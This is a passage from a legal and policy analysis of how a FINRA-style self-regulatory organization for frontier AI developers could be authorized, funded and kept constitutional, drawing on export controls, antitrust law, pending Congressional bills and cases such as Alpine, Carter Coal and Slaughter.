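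The access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait much longer. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The tests cover only cyberattack skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. The order sets no pass mark and no procedure for cases where officials find something alarming.

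Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies therefore cannot use the order as a basis for licensing, but they keep the powers they have under other laws. This is why the Commerce Department could restrict Fable 5 ten days later without violating the order. Trump could delete the clause at any time, but he would still need a statute to require licenses.

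The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) points out another gap in the order, which does not mention any penalty for staying out and so leaves agencies room to create incentives for taking part. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) similarly describes a scheme that is "voluntary in form" but creates a substantial system for reviewing models. An AI SRO could use parts of that system, especially the classified tests, which a private body could not easily build for itself.

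The 60 days ran out on August 1. On August 4, five Senate Democrats complained that basic questions about the framework remained open, according to Senator Mark Warner's office in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Developers could do little about any delay because the order gives them no rights they can enforce in court.

### Export controls

Export controls are the strongest tool the president has, as the Fable 5 case showed. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export too. Commerce can impose the requirement on a single company by letter, without consulting the public. Congress also exempted most of these decisions from the ordinary law on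 judicial review, so a company that objects has few grounds to sue.

The power depends on foreign access, though. Unlike Anthropic in June, a developer that could check its users' nationality could keep serving Americans, so the same order might have much less effect next time. The export regulations also generally exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain freely, so they mostly do not cover published open-weight models.

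The controls also may not cover AI services. Commerce has long advised that a company does not export software merely by letting foreign customers use it over the internet. Anthropic might have argued that its customers received only the model's answers, not the model itself. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

Commerce could in principle use export licenses to support an AI SRO, for example by requiring a license for powerful models and waiving it for those that pass the SRO's tests. Nearly every frontier developer has foreign customers, so this would put heavy pressure on developers to take part. It would be legally risky, because Commerce would need to justify the controls on grounds of national security or foreign policy and could not use them simply to recruit members. Commerce also could not use the controls to raise money, since the 2018 act forbids license application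 fees.

### Creating and paying for the body

A president could not simply order an agency to incorporate a private regulator, because the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 lets an agency create a corporation to act for it only if another law specifically authorizes this. In the 1990s, the Federal Communications Commission told an association of telephone companies to set up two corporations to run subsidies for schools, libraries and rural health care. In 1998 the General Accounting Office, now called the Government Accountability Office, concluded that the commission had exceeded its authority, even though the association had incorporated them. The commission moved the work to another company.

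Developers can form a body themselves, as they did with the Frontier Model Forum. Officials could advise such a body and comment on its standards. But it could bind its members only by contract. A member that disliked a ruling could resign, and the developers most in need of supervision might never join.

Membership fees would also have to be voluntary. An agency cannot charge an industry without authority from Congress, so Thomas's levy on computing power would need a statute.

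### The antitrust danger

Even a voluntary body could expose its members to antitrust liability. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers can usually share a method for testing models without much risk, but agreeing on when to release models is far riskier because developers compete largely by releasing better models sooner.

Suppose four leading developers agree to hold back any model that scores above a certain level on a cyberattack test until they have spent 60 days making it safer. If one of them had planned to release such a model next week, its customers would have to wait two months and keep paying for an older product. A business customer, or a startup that the agreement shut out of the market, could sue all four companies and collect three times its losses if it won.

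The developers would reply that the delay protected the public. The Supreme Court rejected much the same argument in 1978, when a society of engineers defended its ban on price competition by claiming that cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. The developers would do better to argue that a common test helps customers choose a reliable product. Courts often accept this argument for ordinary technical standards, but it is harder to make for an agreement to withhold products, and hardest for the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis has in mind.

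Members can also misuse their votes in an organization whose purpose is honest. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. The Supreme Court refused to give them antitrust immunity. Closed-model companies could use a safety rule against open-weight competitors in the same way.

Encouragement from the White House would not protect companies from antitrust liability. Oil companies that bought up surplus gasoline in the 1930s to support prices argued that federal officials had tacitly approved, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that such approval gave them no immunity. The Justice Department can say in a letter that it has no present intention to sue, but the letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

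#### How supervision by statute changes the position

Two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange show how a statute that gives an agency oversight of a self-regulator can help protect it from antitrust suits. In *Silver* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas dealer without giving him a reason or a hearing. The Court let the dealer's antitrust suit proceed, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's order. In *Gordon* (1975), an investor challenged the fixed commissions that exchange members charged. The Court held that the antitrust laws did not apply because the SEC had authority over the commissions and had used it for years.

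The courts developed that exemption case by case. An AI statute could state it directly and spare developers years of litigation. The exemption should probably cover only conduct that carries out rules the supervising agency has approved, and exclude any agreement on prices or customers. A broader exemption would tempt members to describe ordinary business decisions as safety measures.

#### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

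Without new legislation, the best antitrust protection comes from section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Thomas suggests using it to form a "proto-SRO", a precursor to a self-regulatory organization. The president would first have to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Officials could then invite developers to negotiate an agreement under government supervision. Before the agreement took effect, the attorney general would have to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve its purpose.

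Companies that follow such an agreement have a defense against federal and state antitrust claims. They can still be sued and must prove that they kept to the agreement's terms. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let competing suppliers cooperate in distributing medical equipment during the pandemic.

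Cyberattack tests would fit this law quite well, since power stations and hospitals need protection from hackers. A rule about models that deceive their users would be harder to connect to national defense. The agreement would also bind only the companies that signed it.

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to provide information. President Biden used this power in 2023 to order developers of very large models to report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future president could issue a similar order while that part of the act remained in force, but could not use the power to block a model.

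#### Conditions on federal contracts

Thomas would also have the government buy AI only from developers that follow SRO standards approved by CAISI. The administration has already imposed conditions on the AI it buys. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to ensure by early March that their AI was "truthful" and free of ideological bias, according to MeriTalk.

The president has wide authority over federal purchasing, but only to make it economical and efficient. Several federal appeals courts relied on this limit when they blocked President Biden's rule that employees of federal contractors be vaccinated against Covid-19. A requirement to test the model that an agency is buying should be much easier to defend than a requirement to test everything the seller makes. But under the narrower rule, a developer could sell the government a tested model and release an untested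 one to everyone else.

Together, these tools could produce a working body with several large members, officially approved tests and some antitrust protection. It would have the least leverage over a developer that did not want federal contracts and preferred to release its models early.

### What an authorizing act would have to contain

The most detailed bill to compare with an AI SRO is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Under its July 22 text, the Commerce Department would regulate developers directly, with help from private verifiers it would license. The table compares the bill's provisions with the clauses an AI SRO would need.

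| Clause | What an AI SRO would need | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A named agency that approves rules and can discipline the SRO | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Compulsory membership | A ban on releasing frontier models without belonging to the SRO | No industry body; large developers must register with Commerce |
| Binding rules | Legal force for rules that the supervisor has approved | Commerce writes minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks |
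| Funding | Power to charge the industry for the SRO and its supervisor | Fees cover the cost of registration only |
| Access to models | A right to test models and inspect records before release | The largest developers must open their records, staff and systems to verifiers |
| Antitrust exemption | Protection for safety rules made under supervision | None |
| State law | A list of the state duties that end and those that survive | Bars new state duties on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
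| Judicial review | A court, a legal test and deadlines | Federal district court in Washington, but only after a final order |
| Expiry | An end date or a compulsory review | None |

The bill lacks an antitrust exemption because it does not ask competitors to make rules together. That is a real advantage of direct regulation.

Congress could easily turn the bill's registration clause into a membership clause. The clause bars a large frontier developer from developing or operating a frontier model unless it files a statement with Commerce and pays a fee. Congress could add that the developer must also belong to an approved SRO, much as it required of brokers in 1983. The penalty would have to rise, however, because some developers might prefer paying it to joining. The bill sets it at $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three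 years.

#### State law

Only Congress can give an AI SRO uniform national rules, because an executive order cannot cancel a state statute. The president can have government lawyers oppose state laws in court. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas, including the parts of Illinois's SB 315 that cover the same subjects. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also receive incident reports and sue to enforce the federal rules.

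The word "new" is likely to cause disputes. California could argue that SB 53 was already in force and so imposes nothing new, while developers would reply that Congress meant to replace it. If the developers are right, the bill would also leave a gap, because the ban on state rules would take effect on enactment but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. An AI SRO would need even longer to hire staff and write its first rules, so a careful statute would keep each state duty in force until a federal one replaced it.

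Some of the groups that most want federal legislation oppose any such ban. In a September 16 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked for a national minimum that states could exceed. They also wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set the standards, which is hard to reconcile with an industry body that writes the first draft of every rule.

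#### Courts and the president's other powers

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Roughly, this means a danger that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could last 45 days. During that time the developer could ask the department for a hearing, but a court could hear only constitutional claims. The developer could challenge a final order in court, and the judge would have to set a schedule within ten days.

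Section 8(l) would make this procedure the only way the executive branch, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue to stop any other action taken on that ground. Any AI statute needs a similar clause, because SRO membership is worth much less if Commerce can still shut down an approved model by letter.

The clause has a fairly large loophole. Officials could continue to use export controls by saying that a danger like the one reported in Fable 5 falls short of a catastrophe, or that they were acting for foreign policy reasons. Congress could close the loophole by extending the clause to every restriction based on what a model can do, but presidents of both parties would probably resist losing that much discretion.

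#### Expiry

An end date would force Congress to examine whether the SRO was working, which seems sensible for a new kind of regulator. But it could also close a useful SRO by accident if Congress didn't renew the law in time. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about attacks, lapsed in 2025, and Congress renewed it only until September 30, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter. If an antitrust exemption lapsed, developers might have to stop cooperating immediately. Congress could avoid this by requiring a review after five years and keeping the law in force until it acted.

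### The bills in December 2026

Congress had not passed any law creating an AI SRO by early December 2026, and none of the main bills proposed one. The best-known House measure, the Great American AI Act, never got past a discussion draft. Obernolte and Trahan released it on June 4 with two other Republicans and two other Democrats, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. The 269-page draft covered research, the workforce and other subjects besides frontier models, and would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years.

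The draft satisfied few people. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. The same article said the draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year. The FRONTIER Act followed in July and seems to have developed from the draft's opening part. Both call their main standard "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) defines by weighing a model's benefits against its risks. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the FRONTIER Act.

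Senate negotiators from both parties spent September discussing a different approach. Their plan would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give the federal courts a role, according to Rozen (2026) in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could also block unsafe models and that the law would override state AI laws. The plan would therefore have a supervisor and some power to enforce its standard, but the reports do not mention an industry body. The talks had stalled by September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in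 *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Neither Senate Majority Leader John Thune nor Senator David McCormick of Pennsylvania appears to have published his own bill on frontier AI oversight in 2026. None of the reports on the September negotiations establishes that the draft was Thune's.

Also on September 29, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets any senator block a bill. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), so senators never voted on the bill. An attempt to pass John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act by the same method had failed earlier in the month (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*).

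Two other Senate bills would give government agencies much of the work that Hassabis wants a private body to do:

- Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, introduced in July, would create an AI Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The text from the U.S. Senate (2026) defines frontier models by the dangerous tasks they can perform or could be modified to perform.
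- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, would have the Energy Department test advanced systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that refuse. It went to committee in September 2025, as Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) records. A year later Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, probably this one, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

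Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027 will die. Democrats will then control both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that this change could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws. A new bill would still need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

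## Constitutional limits on giving regulatory power to a private body

A developer that an AI SRO kept off the market would probably challenge the statute itself with two contradictory arguments. The first is that the SRO is private, so Congress has given government power to people who answer to no elected official. The second is that the SRO is really part of the government, so its leaders hold their posts unlawfully because they weren't appointed as the Constitution requires. Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, has made both arguments against FINRA since 2022. Other brokers have done the same in a newer suit, according to InvestmentNews' *Broker-dealers sue FINRA, claim enforcement powers violate the Constitution*. An AI SRO would need enough government supervision to defeat the first argument while remaining private enough to defeat the second.

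### How much control the government must keep

The private nondelegation doctrine comes mainly from two cases about coal. A 1935 law let the largest coal producers and the miners' representatives agree on wages and hours that bound every other mine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people making the rules could have interests opposed to those of the competitors bound by them.

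Congress passed a new coal act in 1937 that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers only assisted the commission, which set the prices itself. Courts still allow a private body to propose rules and help carry them out if an agency has "authority and surveillance" over it and makes the final decision. If a few leading AI laboratories wrote binding rules for their smaller rivals, they would look much like the producers in *Carter Coal* unless the supervising agency could approve, reject or change those rules, as the commission could under the 1937 act.

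The Court applied the same test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company runs the Federal Communications Commission's telephone and internet subsidies and estimates each quarter how much money they will need. The commission uses the estimate to set a charge on telephone companies. The Court found no unlawful delegation because the commission kept the power to make the final decision.

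Under the commission's regulations, the figures count as approved if the commission does not act within 14 days. The ruling therefore gives some support to the similar default in securities law, which lets a FINRA rule take effect when the SEC misses a deadline. But estimating the cost of a subsidy takes much less judgment than deciding which AI models are too dangerous to release, and a court might expect an official to make the decision about AI models deliberately.

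#### The horseracing cases

The closest modern comparison is the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020. It put a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping and racetrack safety, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress modeled the act on securities law but left out the SEC's power to rewrite an SRO's rules. The FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the act. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's views.

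In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, struck down the act for this reason. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have since found that the amendment fixed the problem with rulemaking.

An AI statute's drafters could easily repeat the original mistake by copying the SEC's duty to approve consistent rules but leaving out its separate power to rewrite them, perhaps because the SEC so rarely uses that power. Thomas would include the power but limit the supervisor's edits to the subjects in the SRO's charter, so that a politicized agency could not take over the drafting. Such a limit is probably constitutional. Texas argued that the FTC's new power was too narrow because it extended only to ensuring the Authority's fair administration, but the Fifth Circuit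 disagreed because the FTC can also change rules to further any of the horseracing act's purposes. However, if the limit barred the supervisor from changing a rule solely over a policy disagreement with the SRO, it would bring back the horseshoe problem.

The courts remain divided over enforcement. The Authority can demand documents, conduct searches, impose fines and ask courts for injunctions. Anyone it penalizes can appeal first to an administrative law judge (a hearing official within the government) and then to the FTC. The Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025) held that the act gives the FTC the final say over enforcement as well as rules. The Eighth Circuit also upheld the enforcement provisions in 2024.

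The Fifth Circuit considers after-the-fact review by the FTC insufficient. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) objected that the Authority can investigate, search, fine and sue "without the FTC's say-so". The racing association that won the case reports that the court also said "back-end review" does not make the Authority subordinate (National HBPA's *5th Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down HISA for Third Time*).

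Both positions have some merit. A search or a long investigation can seriously damage a business that the FTC later clears, and an appeal cannot undo that damage. But *Adkins* required supervision, and did not say that an official must approve each step in advance. An agency that had to authorize every request for documents would save little work by using a private body. The Sixth Circuit also pointed out that the Authority had never used its power to sue in federal court, so part of the dispute was hypothetical.

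In June 2025, the Supreme Court vacated all three appeals court judgments and told the courts to reconsider them in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Sixth Circuit upheld the act again that December, and the Fifth Circuit reissued its contrary decision on June 11, 2026. In *Off to the Races*, the law firm FBT Gibbons expected the conflict to return to the Supreme Court.

Until the Court rules, an AI statute would be safer if it satisfied the Fifth Circuit, especially since a developer based in Texas might try to sue there. The supervising agency should at least be able to stop an SRO investigation at any point, and the SRO should need the agency's approval before it subpoenas documents or goes to court. The SEC can relieve FINRA of particular enforcement duties, remove its officers and bring its own cases against brokers. The horseracing act does not expressly give the FTC these powers.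 Thomas would also let the supervising agency enforce the rules directly against developers, and warns that leaving enforcement entirely to the SRO would raise a nondelegation problem.

### Alpine's challenge to FINRA

Alpine had raised its account fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. In 2022 a FINRA panel found this and other charges unreasonable, ordered Alpine to stop, and voted to expel it. Alpine's internal appeal suspended the expulsion but not the order to stop. FINRA then accused the firm of violating the order more than 35,000 times and began a fast-track proceeding. An expulsion under that procedure would have taken effect immediately, before the SEC could review it.

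The D.C. Circuit's *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.* (2024) held that letting FINRA expel a member firm without prior government review probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine. Federal law makes FINRA membership a condition of doing business, so an expelled firm might close before any government body had considered whether it deserved expulsion.

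FINRA and the government replied that the SEC could suspend an expulsion while it considered an appeal. The court found this insufficient for two reasons. A firm had to ask for the suspension and show that its case was exceptional, which could take weeks or months. And even if the SEC granted the request, it would not yet have decided whether FINRA was right.

The ruling was narrow. It was a preliminary decision on an early record, and the court said better evidence about how quickly the SEC grants suspensions might change the result. The court allowed the fast-track hearing to go ahead and accepted that most lesser penalties can take effect before the SEC reviews them, since FINRA can return a fine or withdraw a censure. Judge Justin Walker, who dissented in part, would have stopped the whole proceeding because he thought private citizens could not exercise significant executive power.

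FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC must review a fast-track expulsion before it takes effect. Alpine's case against FINRA then went back to Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington, who had ruled for FINRA at an earlier stage in *Scottsdale Capital Advisors Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (Howell, 2023). On April 23, 2026, she ruled for FINRA again on seven of eight counts and held that she had no jurisdiction over the other, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. She relied heavily on the SEC's "plenary power" to change both FINRA's rules and how FINRA applies them. Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

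Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for other brokers, told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because it depends on a record FINRA compiled. This criticism is weaker in securities cases, because the SEC has long experience of the conduct it judges, but it would be more serious for AI. If the supervising agency could not repeat the SRO's tests or find mistakes in them, it would have the legal power to reverse a decision but little basis for doing so.

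An AI SRO would also lack a defense that FINRA has. The D.C. Circuit stressed that traders fined and expelled one another long before Congress became involved, and that FINRA accused Alpine of breaking only FINRA's own rules. AI developers have no comparable history. An AI SRO's power to keep a model off the market would come entirely from a new federal law, so a court would have more reason to treat that power as governmental.

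The ruling also does not clearly apply to the refusal of a single model. The court's reasoning depended on Alpine having no business other than trading securities. Google could survive on advertising revenue for months without a new model, but a startup with one product might not. If other courts follow *Alpine* closely, the same procedure could be lawful for a large company and unlawful for a small one. Requiring advance agency review for every company would be simpler.

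### Whether the regulator's leaders must be federal officers

The Constitution's Appointments Clause covers "officers of the United States", meaning people who hold continuing positions with significant authority under federal law. The president must appoint the most senior officers with the Senate's consent. Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint the rest, called inferior officers. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the judges who heard the SEC's internal cases were officers, even though the commission could review their decisions.

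No government official appoints FINRA's governors or hearing officers. If they are officers of the United States, nearly all of them are serving unlawfully, and an AI SRO that chose its own staff would have the same defect.

#### From the accounting board to *Slaughter*

Congress has created one regulator that is private in form but governmental for constitutional purposes. After the Enron scandal, it set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to regulate auditors. The board is a nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints its members. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the parties agreed that the members were officers of the United States, and the Supreme Court held that the law protected them too strongly from dismissal. The SEC could remove them only for serious misconduct, and the Court assumed that the president could remove the SEC's own commissioners only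 for cause. The Court struck out the members' protection and left the board in place.

The Supreme Court went much further on June 29, 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss FTC commissioners at will. It overruled the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect them from such dismissal. The Court treated writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing private companies as executive work, which the president must be able to control. It did not say exactly where executive power ends. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of similar agencies at will. The same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history.

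After *Slaughter*, Congress can no longer create an agency whose board the president cannot dismiss. This has made a private AI regulator more attractive to some people, including Thomas, who wants a nonprofit board with that protection. Opponents find the idea more objectionable since the ruling because they regard it as an evasion of it.

#### The foundation's case against FINRA

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) made this objection in a July 22 brief to the D.C. Circuit, writing that the Constitution "forbids privatizing the presidency." The case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*, is an appeal by a broker whom FINRA disciplined.

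The foundation bases its argument on what FINRA does rather than how it is organized. FINRA examines and investigates brokers, enforces federal securities law because Congress requires it to, and can end a broker's career. The SEC can change any of FINRA's rules. The foundation concludes that FINRA is a government agency exercising executive power, so its officials need proper appointments. It relies especially on Judge Walker's observation that FINRA's hearing officers are "near carbon copies" of the SEC judges in *Lucia*. In a *Minnesota Law Review* note, Frank-Holzner (2025) also argued that FINRA's officers exercise significant authority, including when they decide eligibility. An AI SRO that certified models would make the same kind of decision every time it tested one.

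The brief then describes a hypothetical in which Congress replaces the FTC with a private "Federal Trade Corporation". Every business would have to register with the corporation, which could review mergers and cancel registrations, and the president could not dismiss its leaders. Morgan, who also wrote the brief, applies the objection to AI in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) and concludes that neither FINRA nor an AI version of it can be constitutional.

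#### The best reply

The best reply is that the Appointments Clause applies only to government bodies, and courts have a settled test for identifying them. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for constitutional purposes because the government had created it by law, for public ends, and kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. FINRA does not meet this test because brokers formed its predecessor and the government appoints none of its governors. In the PCAOB case, the Court contrasted the accounting board with private SROs, calling the board a "Government-created, Government-appointed entity".

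Lower courts have mostly agreed. Judge Howell wrote in April that "no FINRA employee or board member is an officer of the United States". Even the Fifth Circuit, which struck down the horseracing Authority's enforcement powers, held that the Authority was private under *Lebron* and that its directors did not need federal appointments. The D.C. Circuit left the question open in *Alpine* but could decide it in *Kielczewski*.

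In *Alpine*, the Public Investor Advocate Bar Association, whose members represent investors, argued instead that FINRA's hearing officers are not federal officers because they have no significant power to make independent decisions (PIABA, 2023). This argument is weaker, since the SEC could also overrule the judges in *Lucia*.

The foundation's hypothetical trade corporation is less damaging than it first appears. The foundation says in its brief that such a body would surely violate the private nondelegation doctrine, so courts could stop it without treating every private regulator as a government agency. *Slaughter* also strengthens one answer to the objection, because if the president can now dismiss the SEC's commissioners at will, and they have the final say over FINRA, the president has more control over FINRA's decisions than before.

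The reply is persuasive under existing law, but the Supreme Court could change that law. The majority in *Slaughter* paid close attention to what the FTC did, and a similar approach to FINRA would favor the foundation. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*, the Trump administration opposed Alpine's request for Supreme Court review only because the case was at too early a stage, and did not defend FINRA's structure. The Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

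#### What this means for the board

To stay private under *Lebron*, an AI SRO should be a corporation that developers formed themselves, with a board that the government does not appoint. The Frontier Model Forum, which Thomas proposed in April as the SRO, would meet the first condition. His later plan lets the supervisor veto board candidates and suggests that Congress might name the first independent directors. Neither is a permanent power to appoint a majority of the board, but both would help a challenger argue that the SRO is governmental. It would be safer to have a committee outside the government select the directors.

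Congress could instead copy the accounting board and let the supervising agency appoint the members and dismiss them at will. This would largely remove the appointments and private nondelegation problems, because the SRO would openly be part of the government. But the SRO would lose the independence that Thomas wants. The SEC removed the accounting board's chairman in June 2021, less than two months after a new SEC chairman took office.

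### Fair procedure, juries and self-interested regulators

The Bill of Rights generally restrains the government, not private organizations. Carlton Fields' *FINRA's Sky Isn't Falling Just Yet* notes that challenges to FINRA therefore depend largely on whether it acts as a private body or an arm of the government. If FINRA is private, it can bar a broker who refuses to answer its questions, and the broker cannot rely on the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. Judge Howell rejected Alpine's claim that FINRA violates due process by both bringing and deciding its cases. Brokers' protections in FINRA proceedings come mainly from the Exchange Act's standards for disciplinary hearings.

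Constitutional protections apply again once the supervising agency acts. Howell accepted that the SEC's decisions to confirm or enforce FINRA's penalties are government action, even though FINRA's own hearings are not. A private body can also become a government actor if it becomes too entangled with officials' work, a principle the Supreme Court applied to a school sports association in 2001. An AI SRO would be particularly exposed to this risk. If it used classified government tests, borrowed CAISI's staff and questioned a developer's employees at the request of prosecutors, a court could well decide that the Fifth Amendment applied to the questioning. Congress would be wise to write basic protections into the statute rather than let them depend on whether the SRO's actions count as private or governmental.

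The SEC accused the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy of misleading investors and fined him through its own internal process. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury because the SEC was seeking a monetary punishment for something much like fraud, which courts have long tried before juries. Alpine argued from this decision that brokers facing FINRA penalties should also have juries. Howell did not finally decide this, ruling that Alpine would have to bring the claim directly in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

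Whether a developer fined by an AI SRO has a right to a jury could depend on what the fine is for. Suppose a developer skips a required test and the supervising agency upholds a $10 million fine. The government would cite a 1977 case in which the Supreme Court allowed an agency to fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury. If the developer had instead lied about its results, the case would look more like fraud, and the claim to a jury would be much stronger. Congress could avoid the question by having the agency sue for large fines in federal court. A refusal to certify a model is not a fine, so *Jarkesy* should not prevent it.

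Due process also limits who may sit on the board. In *Carter Coal*, the Supreme Court objected partly because some producers were regulating their competitors. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit relied on that principle to strike down a law that let Amtrak help set standards for the freight railroads it competes with for track. The horseracing Authority survived a similar claim in the Fifth Circuit. Five of its nine directors must come from outside the industry, and the trial court had found no proof that the directors had a financial interest in regulating competitors.

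An OpenAI executive serving on an AI SRO should have no vote on whether Anthropic may release a model. An independent majority would help, but rival developers should also take no part in individual cases, because even one vote from a competitor would give the losing company an argument on appeal.

### Membership, model weights and the First Amendment

Alpine also claimed that compulsory membership violated its First Amendment right not to associate with others, and Howell rejected the claim. An AI developer could make the same argument, particularly if its membership fees paid for lobbying. The statute could reduce the risk by limiting the SRO to regulatory work.

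A ban on publishing model weights would raise a different free-speech question, and no court appears to have decided whether publishing weights is protected speech. Appeals courts held in 2000 and 2001 that computer code can be protected speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. The 2001 decision still upheld an order against posting a program that broke DVD copy protection, because the order targeted what the program did. Weights are harder to defend as speech than ordinary code because people cannot read them. A rule that stopped a researcher from explaining how a model works would be much more vulnerable to challenge than one that stopped the release of a working model.

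### One refusal under three designs

Suppose a startup's only product is a new model. The AI SRO's testers find that it gives too much help with making a dangerous virus. The startup says the test is flawed, and the SRO refuses to certify the model. The table gives the likely result under three versions of the statute.

| Doctrine | Advisory finding | Effective only after agency review | Effective at once |
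|---|---|---|---|
| Private nondelegation | Survives | Survives if the agency decides the merits itself | Fails in the Fifth Circuit and probably in the D.C. Circuit |
| Appointments | Little risk | Some risk from the SRO's hearing officers | Highest risk |
| Due process | Little to challenge | Survives if the agency gives a fair hearing | Weak, since the startup is shut out before an official hears it |
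| Jury trial | No claim | No claim, because no fine | No claim, because no fine |
| First Amendment | Little risk | Open question if the startup wants to publish weights | Same question, with a stronger objection to private censorship |

An **advisory finding** is the safest design because the SRO only publishes its expert opinion, and the startup may release the model anyway. Frazier likewise considers voluntary protocols and nonbinding evaluations constitutionally different from decisions to fine a company or block a model. But the finding must also be advisory in practice. If another law automatically barred uncertified models from banks and hospitals, the startup could argue that the SRO was closing much of its market without any government decision.

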